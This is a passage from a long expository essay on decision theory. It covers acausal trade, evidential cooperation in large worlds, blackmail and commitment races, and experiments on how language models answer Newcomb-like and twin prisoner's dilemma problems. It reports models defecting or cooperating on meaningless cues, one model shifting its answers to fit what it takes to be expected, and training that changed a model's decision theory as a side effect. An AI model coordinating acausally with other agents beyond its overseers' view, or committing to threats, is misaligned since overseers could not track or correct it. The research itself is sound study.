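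The definition of program equilibrium also uses the causalist's way of comparing options, which is to change one player's program while keeping the other's the same. A proof that two FairBots are in equilibrium therefore can't show that this comparison is the wrong one.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem that clarifies the role of the causal channel. If each player can always change what her program does without changing what the other program observes, then pairs of programs can sustain only the Nash equilibria of the original game in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. If twins had to submit programs that couldn't read each other, they would be back in the original twin dilemma, and the four views would disagree about which program to submit.

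Critch, however, thinks that FairBot raises a problem for CDT. Suppose two FairBots in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment. By then each has finished reading the other's code, so printing "defect" instead of "cooperate" could not affect the other's answer. From a causal point of view, each seems to have a reason to defect. Critch replies that it is logically impossible for one to defect while the other cooperates, because a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

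That is true, but it doesn't refute CDT. The person who submits the program has a real choice and a causal reason to submit FairBot, while the program only carries out its instructions. We could instead treat the program as an agent still deciding what to print. It would then face a version of Newcomb's problem in which the other program's proof replaces the forecast. A defender of CDT will say the program should print "defect" if it can, and a defender of FDT will say the program should compare only outcomes in which the proof is correct.

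## Bargaining with parties one can never reach

Twins can cooperate because they reason alike, and programs can because they can read each other's code. Some theorists think you could also strike a bargain with strangers who want different things and whom you will never contact in any way. Suppose a civilization is so far away that no signal can pass between it and you. You may still care what happens there, and its inhabitants may care what happens here. Both sides could then gain if each served the other's values as well as its own. *Non-causal bargaining*, also called acausal trade, means reaching such an arrangement through linked or predicted choices alone.

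Oesterheld (2017) gives an example in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little is left to prevent where you live. You can prevent a little more, which is worth 1 to you, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to people elsewhere who value such things. Someone far away cares mainly about art and already has plenty of it, but she could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. You would both do better if each helped the other, but neither will ever find out whether the other did.

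### Prediction and correlation

Such choices might be linked in two ways. One is trade by mutual prediction, in which each party models the other in enough detail to tell what it will do, and helps only if it predicts that the other will help too. This gives each a reason to help, much as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game. But to predict you, the other party must predict your prediction of it, and so on without end. FairBot avoids this regress by using proofs, but it is given its opponent's code, whereas a distant party would have to work out for itself which minds exist and how they think. Oesterheld observes that people usually discuss this kind of trade only in connection with superintelligent AI.

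The other way is *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which extends Hofstadter's superrationality to agents with different values. It requires only that the agents' decisions be correlated. If the universe is large enough, some distant agents are probably thinking about this question in much the same way as you. Your decision to help people with other values is then evidence that those agents will decide to help too, and some of them can produce what you value.

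Under ECL, the party you help doesn't have to be the one who helps you. Suppose Ann can help only Ben, Ben can help only Cleo, and Cleo can help only Ann. If they reason alike, Ann's decision to help Ben is evidence that Cleo will help her, although Ann can do nothing for Cleo. Mutual prediction between pairs would not lead them to cooperate, because no two of them can help each other.

Information also affects the two mechanisms differently. A trader who relies on prediction needs to know a lot about her partner, but under ECL such knowledge can stop her choice from being evidence about her partner's. Oesterheld imagines a game with 20 players who think alike. Each can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. They get $38 each if they all give and $5 each if they all take. As you go to post your answer, a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells you that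 18 of the other 19 will take the money. Your choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking the $5. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, nearly everyone will take the money and the predictions will come true. Updateless players avoid this by keeping to a policy of giving no matter what they hear.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) doubts that the two mechanisms are sharply distinct. To decide what your choice indicates about a similar but not identical agent, you have to think about how that agent would reason while it tries to work out the same thing about you, which is already close to mutual prediction.

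### When giving pays

Suppose that you and a distant party can each give up 1 unit of your own good to produce 3 units of the other's. Relative to a world in which nobody gives, your results are:

| | The other party gives | The other party keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | 2 | −1 |
| **You keep** | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Let *a* be the probability that the other party gives if you give, and *b* the probability that it gives if you keep. The evidential values are:

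- Give: 3*a* − 1
- Keep: 3*b*

Giving is better than keeping if 3*a* − 1 is greater than 3*b*, which means that *a* − *b* must be more than 1/3. Keeping can therefore be better even when the other party is likely to give. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 80%, giving is worth 1.7 and keeping is worth 2.4. But if *a* is 45% and *b* is 5%, giving is better, because it is worth 0.35 and keeping is worth 0.15.

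Keeping is better by 1 whatever the other party does, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends keeping, just as it recommends defecting against a twin. Functional decision theory (FDT) counts only the part of the difference between *a* and *b* that comes from shared reasoning.

A causalist who expected to be copied tomorrow would commit today to cooperating with her copies. But as Oesterheld points out, this doesn't extend to distant strangers, because they don't get their way of thinking from her future self. He thinks the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics allows one partial exception. On that interpretation, the universe keeps splitting into branches, so a commitment she makes now would carry over into all her future branches.

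### Many weak links

A difference of more than 1/3 is a lot to expect from a single stranger. Oesterheld replies that the number of agents may make up for the weak correlation between your decision and each of theirs. If your decision to cooperate makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you should expect 10 million more of them to do so.

However, some of the agents who think like you will also share your values. If they give too, they produce less of what you want. Suppose that a billion distant agents share your values and another billion have the other party's, that everyone cares about the total amount of their own good wherever it is, and that each of them faces the same choice as you. The result depends on how much your giving raises the probability that each of them gives:

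| Increase for agents with other values | Increase for agents who share your values | Units of your good gained | Units of your good lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | 30 million | 10 million |
| 1 point | 2 points | 30 million | 20 million |
| 1 point | 5 points | 30 million | 50 million |

The one unit you give up yourself hardly matters. With equal numbers on each side, giving is worthwhile if your choice is more than a third as strongly linked to the choices of people with other values as to those of people who share yours. Giving can therefore be worthwhile even when all the links are very weak, as long as the links to people with other values aren't much weaker than the rest. In Treutlein's general model, you likewise weigh what you gain from agents with other values against what you lose when agents like you compromise.

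Agents who never cooperate don't change this calculation, because they act the same way whatever you choose. You may end up helping many of them, but your reason for giving depends only on the agents whose choices are linked to yours.

### Choosing the terms

In these examples, each party either gives or keeps. Usually, though, many compromises are possible, some better for one side and some for the other, and nobody can negotiate. Treutlein illustrates the problem with Alice, who has 10 units of a resource, and Bob, who has 5. They live in different places, and each can spend units on Alice's good or on Bob's. Each unit spent on Alice's good is worth 1 to her in either place. Bob's good has diminishing returns. Spending *x* units on it in one place is worth √(2*x*) to him.

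If Alice and Bob each spend all their units on their own good, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. This is wasteful, because if each instead spent one unit on the other's good, Alice would still get 10 but Bob would get √2 + √8, or about 4.24. The first unit Alice spends on Bob's good is worth much more to him than the fifth unit he spends on it himself.

An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Treutlein proves that cooperators can reach such an outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice and Bob use different weights, one of them gives up more of Alice's good than the other would for the same benefit to Bob. Both can then gain by adjusting their spending in opposite directions. If both maximize Alice's utility plus twice Bob's, for example, each will spend 2 units on Bob's good, because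 beyond that point another unit spent on his good is worth less than half as much to him as a unit spent on Alice's good is to her.

Oesterheld had argued for the same conclusion without a formal proof. The conclusion is demanding, since it means your own values get no extra weight in your decisions just because you are the one deciding. The proof assumes that possible trade-offs vary smoothly and that each person's utility is the sum of the values they assign to what happens in each place. The second assumption excludes, for example, people who care about average welfare across the universe.

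The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. In the following table, both spend the same amount on Bob's good, and every row is Pareto optimal:

| Amount each spends on Bob's good | Weight on Bob's utility | Alice gets | Bob gets | Product of their gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.58 | 12.50 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 1.73 | 12.00 | 3.46 | 0.60 |
| 1.85 | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 | 0.89 |
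| 2.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 | 4.00 | 0.84 |
| 2.50 | 2.24 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 0 |

The first row gives all the gains to Alice and the last gives them all to Bob. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximizes the product of the gains, where a gain is how much more someone gets than she would without a deal. In this example, each of them would spend about 1.85 units on Bob's good.

This rule is attractive partly because it doesn't require comparing Alice's utility with Bob's. If we measured Bob's utility in units half the size, every product would double and the same row would still have the largest product. The rule also never leaves anyone worse off than having no deal. Oesterheld had suggested rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance and maximizing the total, but Treutlein shows that this can leave someone worse off. In Treutlein's counterexample, one party can give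 up 1 to benefit the other by 3, and the other has nothing to offer in return. The variances are already equal, so maximizing the total requires the gift, but the giver has no reason to agree to it.

### Would strangers choose the same rule?

Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a *focal point*, an option that people who can't communicate choose because it stands out. The formula is simple, several sets of plausible principles lead to it, and it also emerges from models in which impatient bargainers take turns making offers. Its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could have gained. Treutlein found that searches for the Nash solution returned more than ten times as many academic papers as searches for its rival, but concedes that this may be partly because Nash is famous and published first.

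This is weak evidence about what distant thinkers would choose, since economists on Earth read the same textbooks. But a small mismatch between the solutions two parties choose might not matter much. In Alice and Bob's case, under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution each would spend about 2.02 units on Bob's good. If Alice follows the Nash solution and Bob follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Alice gets about 11.13 and Bob about 3.93, which is still more than either would get alone.

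Treutlein also proves that the Nash solution can be a dependency equilibrium, Spohn's concept in which each player's expectations about the others vary with her own choice. But so is any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium. Many compromises could therefore be stable if the parties had the right expectations, but this doesn't give them a reason to expect any particular one.

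### Do people with other values think like you?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with the choices of those who share their values than with the choices of those who don't. If so, our situation may match the last row of the table with a billion agents on each side, where giving loses more than it gains.

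In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim also argues that two people's decisions are linked only if they accept the same decision theory, form beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. A person's mood, or who happened to tell her about an idea, could change her conclusion, so even her own decisions on two different days might not be linked. Jim compares agents who nevertheless think alike to animals that look and behave alike, which usually have a common ancestor. A shared origin would tend to give agents similar values as well as similar reasoning.

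Oesterheld replies that a way of making decisions can be combined with almost any goals. Someone who follows EDT may want to reduce suffering, create art or do something else. Defenders of ECL also expect successful reasoners to come to think more alike, whatever their goals. On this view, two very different civilizations could face the same abstract question of whether to commit to helping other cooperators, even if the actions available to them have nothing in common.

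The fragility of the links is not a decisive objection, because if moods and accidents weaken every link equally, the comparison between the two groups stays the same. The point about common origins is more serious because it affects one group more than the other. Oesterheld's reply shows that people with different values can reason alike, but not that they do so often enough. How often they must do so depends on the terms of trade. If each unit you gave up produced 100 units for others instead of 3, your link to people with different values would need to be only slightly more than a hundredth as strong as your link to people who share your values.

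Another worry is that some agents might tend to do the opposite of what you do. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter much. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others cooperate. There is also a limit to how negatively correlated the members of a large group can be. If Ben always does the opposite of Ann, and Cleo always does the opposite of Ben, then Cleo always does the same as Ann.

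### Not knowing who is there or what they want

Even a well-correlated cooperator needs to know what the other party values. In the simple example, suppose recipients value only half of the gifts. Each gift is then worth 1.5 on average instead of 3, and the required difference in probability rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

Oesterheld accepts that we can't tell what distant agents would think about most specific questions, such as whether to legalize marijuana. But he thinks biological and cultural evolution provide weak evidence about what such agents tend to value. He recommends actions that many kinds of agents would probably welcome, such as promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. Jim objects that this describes cooperators in general, but you need to know about the ones whose choices are linked to yours, and they may be a very unusual group. If you guess wrong about them,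 you give up something you value and get nothing in return.

Doubt about whether these agents exist is less of an obstacle. Oesterheld points out that several well-supported theories in physics imply a universe far larger than the part we can observe. He adds that even if you think distant agents have only a 50% chance of existing, your choice matters much more if they do, so you should give that possibility more weight. This argument doesn't work for someone who cares about average welfare, because she would have more influence in a small universe. Treutlein's model also assumes a finite number of agents, but the kind of universe most likely to contain enough of them is infinite. If the total amount of what you value is infinite whatever you do, you need another way to compare your options.

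Doubt about the other party can also reduce the gains more than one might expect, which Treutlein calls a "double decrease", following Stuart Armstrong. Suppose there are two kinds of agents with equal resources, and each kind's good has square-root returns. If each kind thinks half of the other agents are of the opposite kind, the best symmetrical compromise raises everyone's expected utility by 41%. If each kind thinks only a quarter are, the increase falls to about 5%. Each agent expects fewer partners, and each partner also has less reason to give, so the share of resources that each kind spends on the other's good falls from 50% to 10%. The gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster.

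### When the bargain comes apart

A compromise among many parties can also fail if some of them can make a separate deal that benefits everyone in their group. Treutlein shows that this can happen with the Nash solution. Whether any compromise avoids this problem depends on how the remaining parties would respond. If they would pursue only their own goals, there may be no stable compromise, because cooperation between two parties can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

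It is also unclear what counts as having no deal in ECL. The Nash solution measures gains relative to the outcome without a deal, but ECL has no talks that could break down. The obvious choice is what would happen if everyone considered only their own values. In ordinary bargaining, however, someone can improve her position by threatening to do something worse if there is no agreement. Treutlein finds that measuring gains from the outcome of such threats can leave some parties worse off than if everyone had considered only their own values. Perhaps threats should be irrelevant in ECL, since it involves no explicit ones, but Treutlein leaves the question open.

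The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists much of the research on ECL, including some of the center's own, and says ECL is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

### Blackmail

Someone who can predict you can threaten you as well as trade with you. In ordinary blackmail, unlike XOR blackmail, the blackmailer threatens to harm you unless you pay, and would have no reason to harm you otherwise. Suppose he demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost you $10,000. Carrying out the threat is a nuisance for him, so he threatens only people who he predicts will pay, but he always carries out a threat if the victim refuses. If his predictions are right with probability *r*, the expected losses are:

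- Policy of paying: *r* × $1,000
- Policy of refusing: (1 − *r*) × $10,000

Refusing is the better policy if *r* is more than 10/11, or about 91%. If he is right 99% of the time, people who would pay lose $990 on average and people who would refuse lose $100. The policy deters him because he can see that he would gain nothing by threatening someone who follows it.

FDT and updateless decision theory (UDT) therefore recommend refusing, even after the threat has arrived. Critics find this irrational, because you now face a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000, and it is too late to deter the threat. CDT and EDT both recommend paying, assuming that nobody else will find out and try the same thing.

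DiGiovanni argues this way against paying Parfit's driver once you are safely in town. DiGiovanni cares only about what happens in the real world and sees no independent reason to act as an earlier self would have wanted. A victim of blackmail could likewise argue that she has no reason to suffer a real loss for the sake of cases in which nobody threatened her.

Defenders of refusing can reply that the blackmailer's prediction was about this very decision, and that people who accept the critics' argument are the ones he threatens.

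The policy also works only against blackmailers whose threats depend on what they predict. If someone threatens everybody regardless, refusing costs you $10,000 each time and doesn't prevent any threats. This gives a blackmailer a reason to commit to making and carrying out threats whatever he predicts, because he profits if you respond to that commitment by giving in.

### Racing to commit

Such bargaining can lead to a *commitment race*, in which each party tries to bind itself before the other does. Suppose two people must divide $10, and they get nothing if their demands total more than that. If one commits to demanding $9 and the other knows this, the other does best by accepting $1. Each therefore wants to commit first, but if both commit to demanding $9, neither gets anything.

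Committing "first" here means committing before working out what the other party will do, whether or not that is earlier in time. The other party may then discover your commitment and adapt to it, whereas if you think long enough to discover that it has committed itself, you will have a reason to adapt. The race is therefore possible even between parties who can never meet, provided they can predict each other. They would do better if both thought carefully before committing, but each has a reason to commit early, when it knows little about the world or the other party.

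The parties may clash even if neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose Alice commits to cooperating only if she gets her share under the Nash solution, which is 11.31. Bob prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and commits to cooperating only if he gets 4.02. No division gives both what they demand, so Alice goes back to 10 and Bob to 3.16. Without these commitments, they would have lost very little from the same disagreement. If each had also committed to punishing unfair demands, they could end up worse off than if they had never considered a bargain.

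### Does updatelessness help?

UDT might seem to solve the problem. A party that refuses to give in to commitments made in order to exploit it gives nobody a reason to make them. Yudkowsky argues that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments will get into such races. In his version of the $10 game, he thinks $5 each is fair. If someone insists on $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person's demand is then worth slightly less than

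5/6 × $6 = $5

so it is no better for them than asking for a fair share. Committing earlier doesn't help them either, because his response stays the same. It also avoids all-out conflict with someone who honestly believes that $6 is fair, since they will still reach a deal about five times out of six.

This policy has the same drawback as refusing blackmail. When Yudkowsky rejects the demand, he gets nothing instead of $4, which a critic would call irrational because the demand is already fixed. The policy also requires him to decide what is fair before he considers what the other person will demand. That is easy when two people in the same position are splitting $10, but much harder when the parties have different resources and values.

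Others think updatelessness makes the race worse. Adopting UDT is like making a huge number of commitments at once, because you bind yourself to whatever policy looks best under your prior. You therefore have a reason to adopt it early, before you learn things that other parties could use to influence you. But the earlier you adopt it, the less thought has gone into your prior, so you may commit to something disastrous. Open-minded updatelessness would let you correct some of these mistakes, but an opponent who knows you will reconsider may be able to exploit you.

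Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and is less confident than Yudkowsky that there is a good solution even in theory. Dai doesn't see how to extend Yudkowsky's answer from one simple game to a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agrees that he has no way to derive it from first principles. Dai also thinks the best anyone can do may be to race as cleverly as they can, or to combine racing with trade.

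## What people and language models choose

Surveys and experiments can show how often people and AI systems take one box, and sometimes how they reach that choice, but not which choice is rational. A causalist can accept every result below and still think the one-boxers made a mistake. The results matter more directly to anyone hoping to cooperate through linked choices, because how much you can infer about another agent's choice from your own depends on how such agents actually decide.

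### How people answer

In his 1969 essay, Nozick wrote that almost everyone he asked found the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious. But they divided almost evenly, and each half thought the other was being silly. Later counts vary with who is answering:

| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, PhilPapers survey, 2009 | 21% | 31% |
| Philosophers, PhilPapers survey, 2020 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
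| Letters to Scientific American, 1973 | 60% | 25% |
| Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 1992 | 65% | 35% |

Philosophers lean towards two-boxing, but many take neither side. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 users of LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had argued for one-boxing for years, about nine times as many people favoured one box as two. Oesterheld compared many polls on Newcomb's problem and found that the larger ones tend to split almost evenly, with one-boxing slightly ahead.

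The letters show that people who make the same choice can have different reasons. Some readers told Gardner that their choice would depend on when the predictor examined them. If it examined them after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try hard to settle on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes without hesitation. He expected to lose the million, but wanted to show his willingness to gamble on his own free will. He counts as a two-boxer in a tally, although he wasn't trying to get the most money.

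The size of the prizes may also affect how many respondents take one box. If one-boxers are right, a two-boxer gives up about $1 million, but if two-boxers are right, a one-boxer gives up only $1,000. Someone who can't decide between the theories might take one box to risk the smaller loss, without believing that one-boxing is correct.

### Cooperating only in the dark

Shafir and Tversky gave 40 students a version of Newcomb's problem at the end of a session of computer games. The students played for points, which they could exchange for money. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. The students read that a program had predicted this choice from their earlier ones, and that it had been very successful so far. Of the 40 students, 65% took only the second box.

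The earlier games included prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. Usually the students chose without knowing what the opponent had done, but sometimes they found out first:

| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 37% |

Many students cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, even though they defected when they knew she had cooperated and when they knew she had defected. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that the students acted as if they could influence the other player, not that they believed they could.

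If a player thinks her opponent reasons much as she does, evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends cooperating before she learns the opponent's choice and defecting afterward, because her choice is evidence about the opponent's only until she learns what the opponent did. The experiment shows that learning the other player's choice reduces cooperation, but not that the students were estimating correlations. They may simply have felt uneasy about defecting and lost that feeling once they knew the result, and 63% of them defected even when they didn't know the other player's choice.

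### Testing knowledge and attitude separately

Researchers can ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, hundreds of such questions and repeat each as often as they like. But a model might take both boxes because it favours causal decision theory (CDT) or because it has misunderstood the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore published a set of questions in 2024 that tests a model's understanding of such problems separately from which decision theory it favours.

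The set, now called DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of these have a correct answer, such as questions about what CDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 have no correct answer and ask what the model itself would do or which theory it agrees with.

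When the best models take one box, it is now rarely because they don't know what a causalist would say. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly.

### Better models favour CDT less

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the models that did best on the capability questions also tended to give the answers of evidential decision theory (EDT) to the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among recent Claude models, and also reports that a single model agreed with EDT more often when it spent more effort on reasoning.

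The makers of the question set then compared the companies. They used the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when there is no such relation:

| Agreement with EDT compared with | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the capability questions | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| A ranking of general ability | 0.95 | 0.44 |
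| Release date | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The correlation for the capability questions is about 0.80 across all companies and still 0.78 without Anthropic's models. The trend is therefore not limited to Anthropic, though it is much more consistent among Anthropic's models. Newer models are usually also more capable, so these correlations can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other changes between models.

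It's unclear what causes the trend. There are several candidates:

- **Better models carry out the same preference more reliably.** All models might lean equally towards EDT, with weaker ones making more mistakes about what it recommends. The question set's makers tested this by comparing capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general ability still helped to predict its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario.
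- **The training text favours one-boxing.** Much of what people write online about decision theory comes from LessWrong or from people it influenced. If Anthropic uses more of this text than other companies, and other companies train on Claude's answers, the preference could spread between them.
- **Models defer to what they think is expected.** In one test, Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.
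- **Better reasoning leads away from CDT.** One-boxers will like this explanation, but a causalist can answer that better models are just better at absorbing a popular error.

The test of the first explanation is evidence against it, at least as a full explanation. The others are still possible, and more than one could be true. Even if the last is true, agreement among models would be weak support for one-boxing, because the models learned from many of the same texts and their judgements are far from independent.

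### EDT or FDT?

Most of the attitude questions don't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), so an apparent trend towards one could be a trend towards the other, as Yudkowsky suspects. When researchers asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct decision theory, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10.

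One of those was XOR blackmail, with a scandal in place of termites. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT recommends, but it also recognized the problem, named the paper it came from and noted the paper's answer. A model trained on the literature may be recalling a published answer, so its choice in a famous case is weak evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar one.

An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, fits the FDT explanation less well. It did not fully agree with EDT on 17 of the relevant questions, and the question set's makers think that EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of these. One was a disguised smoking lesion, in which Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend smoking. Answers to some other attitude questions depend on more than decision theory. One, for example, is about whether an AI assistant must warn a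 programmer that her program will learn to behave like a causalist. A model that prefers EDT could still answer that no warning is needed.

A small trial in early 2026 found another sign that models don't follow any theory strictly. Seven leading models all took one box in the standard problem. The experimenter then cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected value is then about $991 for one box and $1,010 for two, so EDT and FDT, like CDT, recommend taking both. DeepSeek V3.2 did this calculation and switched to two boxes. Grok 4 got nearly the same figures and still took one box, which no theory in this dispute recommends at that accuracy. The trial used only a few prompts per model, so it doesn't show how often such answers occur.

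### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each model answered ten times at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

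| Models | Response as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates most at 80% (7 times in 10), then falls back to never |
| GPT-4o | mixes both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

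The six models in the first row all reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

Kundu and colleagues also used another model to classify the reasons players wrote for their choices. Players nearly always mentioned getting the best result for themselves and seldom mentioned the total for both. The share of answers containing superrational reasoning, in Hofstadter's sense, rose with the score, reaching as high as 96%. So the models seem to have cooperated mostly because they thought it would benefit them, not out of generosity. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a causalist, treating the other player's choice as beyond its control even at a score of 100%. The written reasoning fits the choices well here, though such reasoning isn't always an accurate record of what produced an answer.

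Most of the others read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and then had to guess what that player would do otherwise. Suppose each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2, so that both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A model that assumes the other player will otherwise defect should cooperate when the score is above 50%. A model that assumes the other player will otherwise do the opposite of what it does should cooperate only above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was much more common.

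### Similarity equilibrium

To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium*. It applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs, and it starts from everyone using the same strategy *s*. A player considers switching to another strategy, *s′*. In a Nash equilibrium she assumes that everyone else would stay with *s*. Here she assumes that each other player would switch with her with probability *b* and would otherwise stay. The strategy *s* is a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on that assumption. For two players, this means that for every *s′*,

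u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s)

where the first entry is her own strategy and the second is the other player's.

Take the game in which each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player who considers defecting expects the other to defect too with probability *b*, and otherwise to go on cooperating, so she expects

*b* × 0 + (1 − *b*) × 2 = 2 − 2*b*

If both players are cooperating, a player who considers defecting expects more than the 1 they get from cooperating if *b* is below 1/2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only when *b* is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, a player who considers cooperating expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1, which is more than the 0 they get from defecting if *b* is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give the same threshold for the dilemma their models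 played.

When *b* is 0, nobody switches with you, and a similarity equilibrium is just a symmetric Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, everybody switches with you, so the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for all of them, as Hofstadter's superrational thinkers do. When *b* is close to 1, an equilibrium can't be much worse than that strategy. With two players, each loses at most 1 − *b* times the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. In the example, payoffs run from −1 to 2, so at *b* = 0.9 each player loses at most 0.3 points.

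When *b* is between 0 and 1, some games have no similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe what models do. They don't claim that it is rational, because a causalist would reject it.

### A score that means nothing

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other player will do in this game. Kundu and colleagues tested whether five of the models took this into account. They told the models which test the score came from. The tests ranged from Newcomb-like problems to everyday interests, and two compared random die rolls or coin tosses.

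The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score measured only random noise. DeepSeek and Gemma usually recognized that such a score was meaningless, but when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment from 2004 in which people were more willing to help a stranger who shared their birthday.

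Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. Their answers often differed on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and they defected almost every time when given similarity scores based on how often those answers agreed. When they instead read one another's answers and explanations, they rated themselves as much more similar and usually cooperated.

An evidentialist should ignore a similarity score based on coin tosses. Models that cooperate anyway may have learned to treat a high score as a cue to cooperate, without checking whether it is evidence of anything. This weakens the evidence that the models were responding to a link between choices.

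### Training a model against copies of itself

If a model's attitude comes from its training, different training might reverse it. In August 2026, researchers tested this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They used *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that score well. Kimi played prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself with the same prompt. Usually, as in the game above, each player could give up 1 point to give the other 2.

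For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 answers. The researchers scored each one by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, then reinforced the answers that beat the group's average and discouraged the rest. In a large group, the scores are as follows:

| Share of answers that cooperate | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
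| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Defecting always scores 1 point more than cooperating, so each round of training makes it more common, while the average score falls towards 0. Kimi would have scored higher if it had always cooperated. But the training method compares individual answers while holding the rest of the group fixed, as a causalist compares acts, so it never compares how Kimi would score if it always cooperated with how it would score if it always defected.

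After 70 rounds of training, Kimi's answers had changed even on abstract questions. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from EDT to CDT and 2 switched the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor. Kimi never agreed before training that it was irrational to cooperate with a twin, but agreed 18 times out of 20 afterwards.

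The researchers caution that they chose a very simple set-up to produce the effect with few resources. Companies are unlikely to train models on games that resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely, and the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied settings. Further training might also easily reverse it. The experiment shows that training can change a model's decision theory as a side effect, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

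It also raises a question about what EDT recommends to such a model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies have the same probability of cooperating but can still make different choices. How much your choice tells you about your copy's therefore depends on how well you know that probability:

| What you believe about your probability of cooperating | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
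|---|---|---|
| It is either 0% or 100%, and you don't know which | 1 | 0 |
| It could equally be anything from 0% to 100% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| It is exactly 50% | 0 | 1 |

If you already know exactly how likely you are to cooperate, your choice gives you no further evidence about what your copy will do, so EDT recommends defecting. The tickle defence relies on the same point. A model that defects against its copy could therefore be either a causalist or an evidentialist with accurate information about its own tendencies.

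### What learning algorithms do in Newcomb's problem

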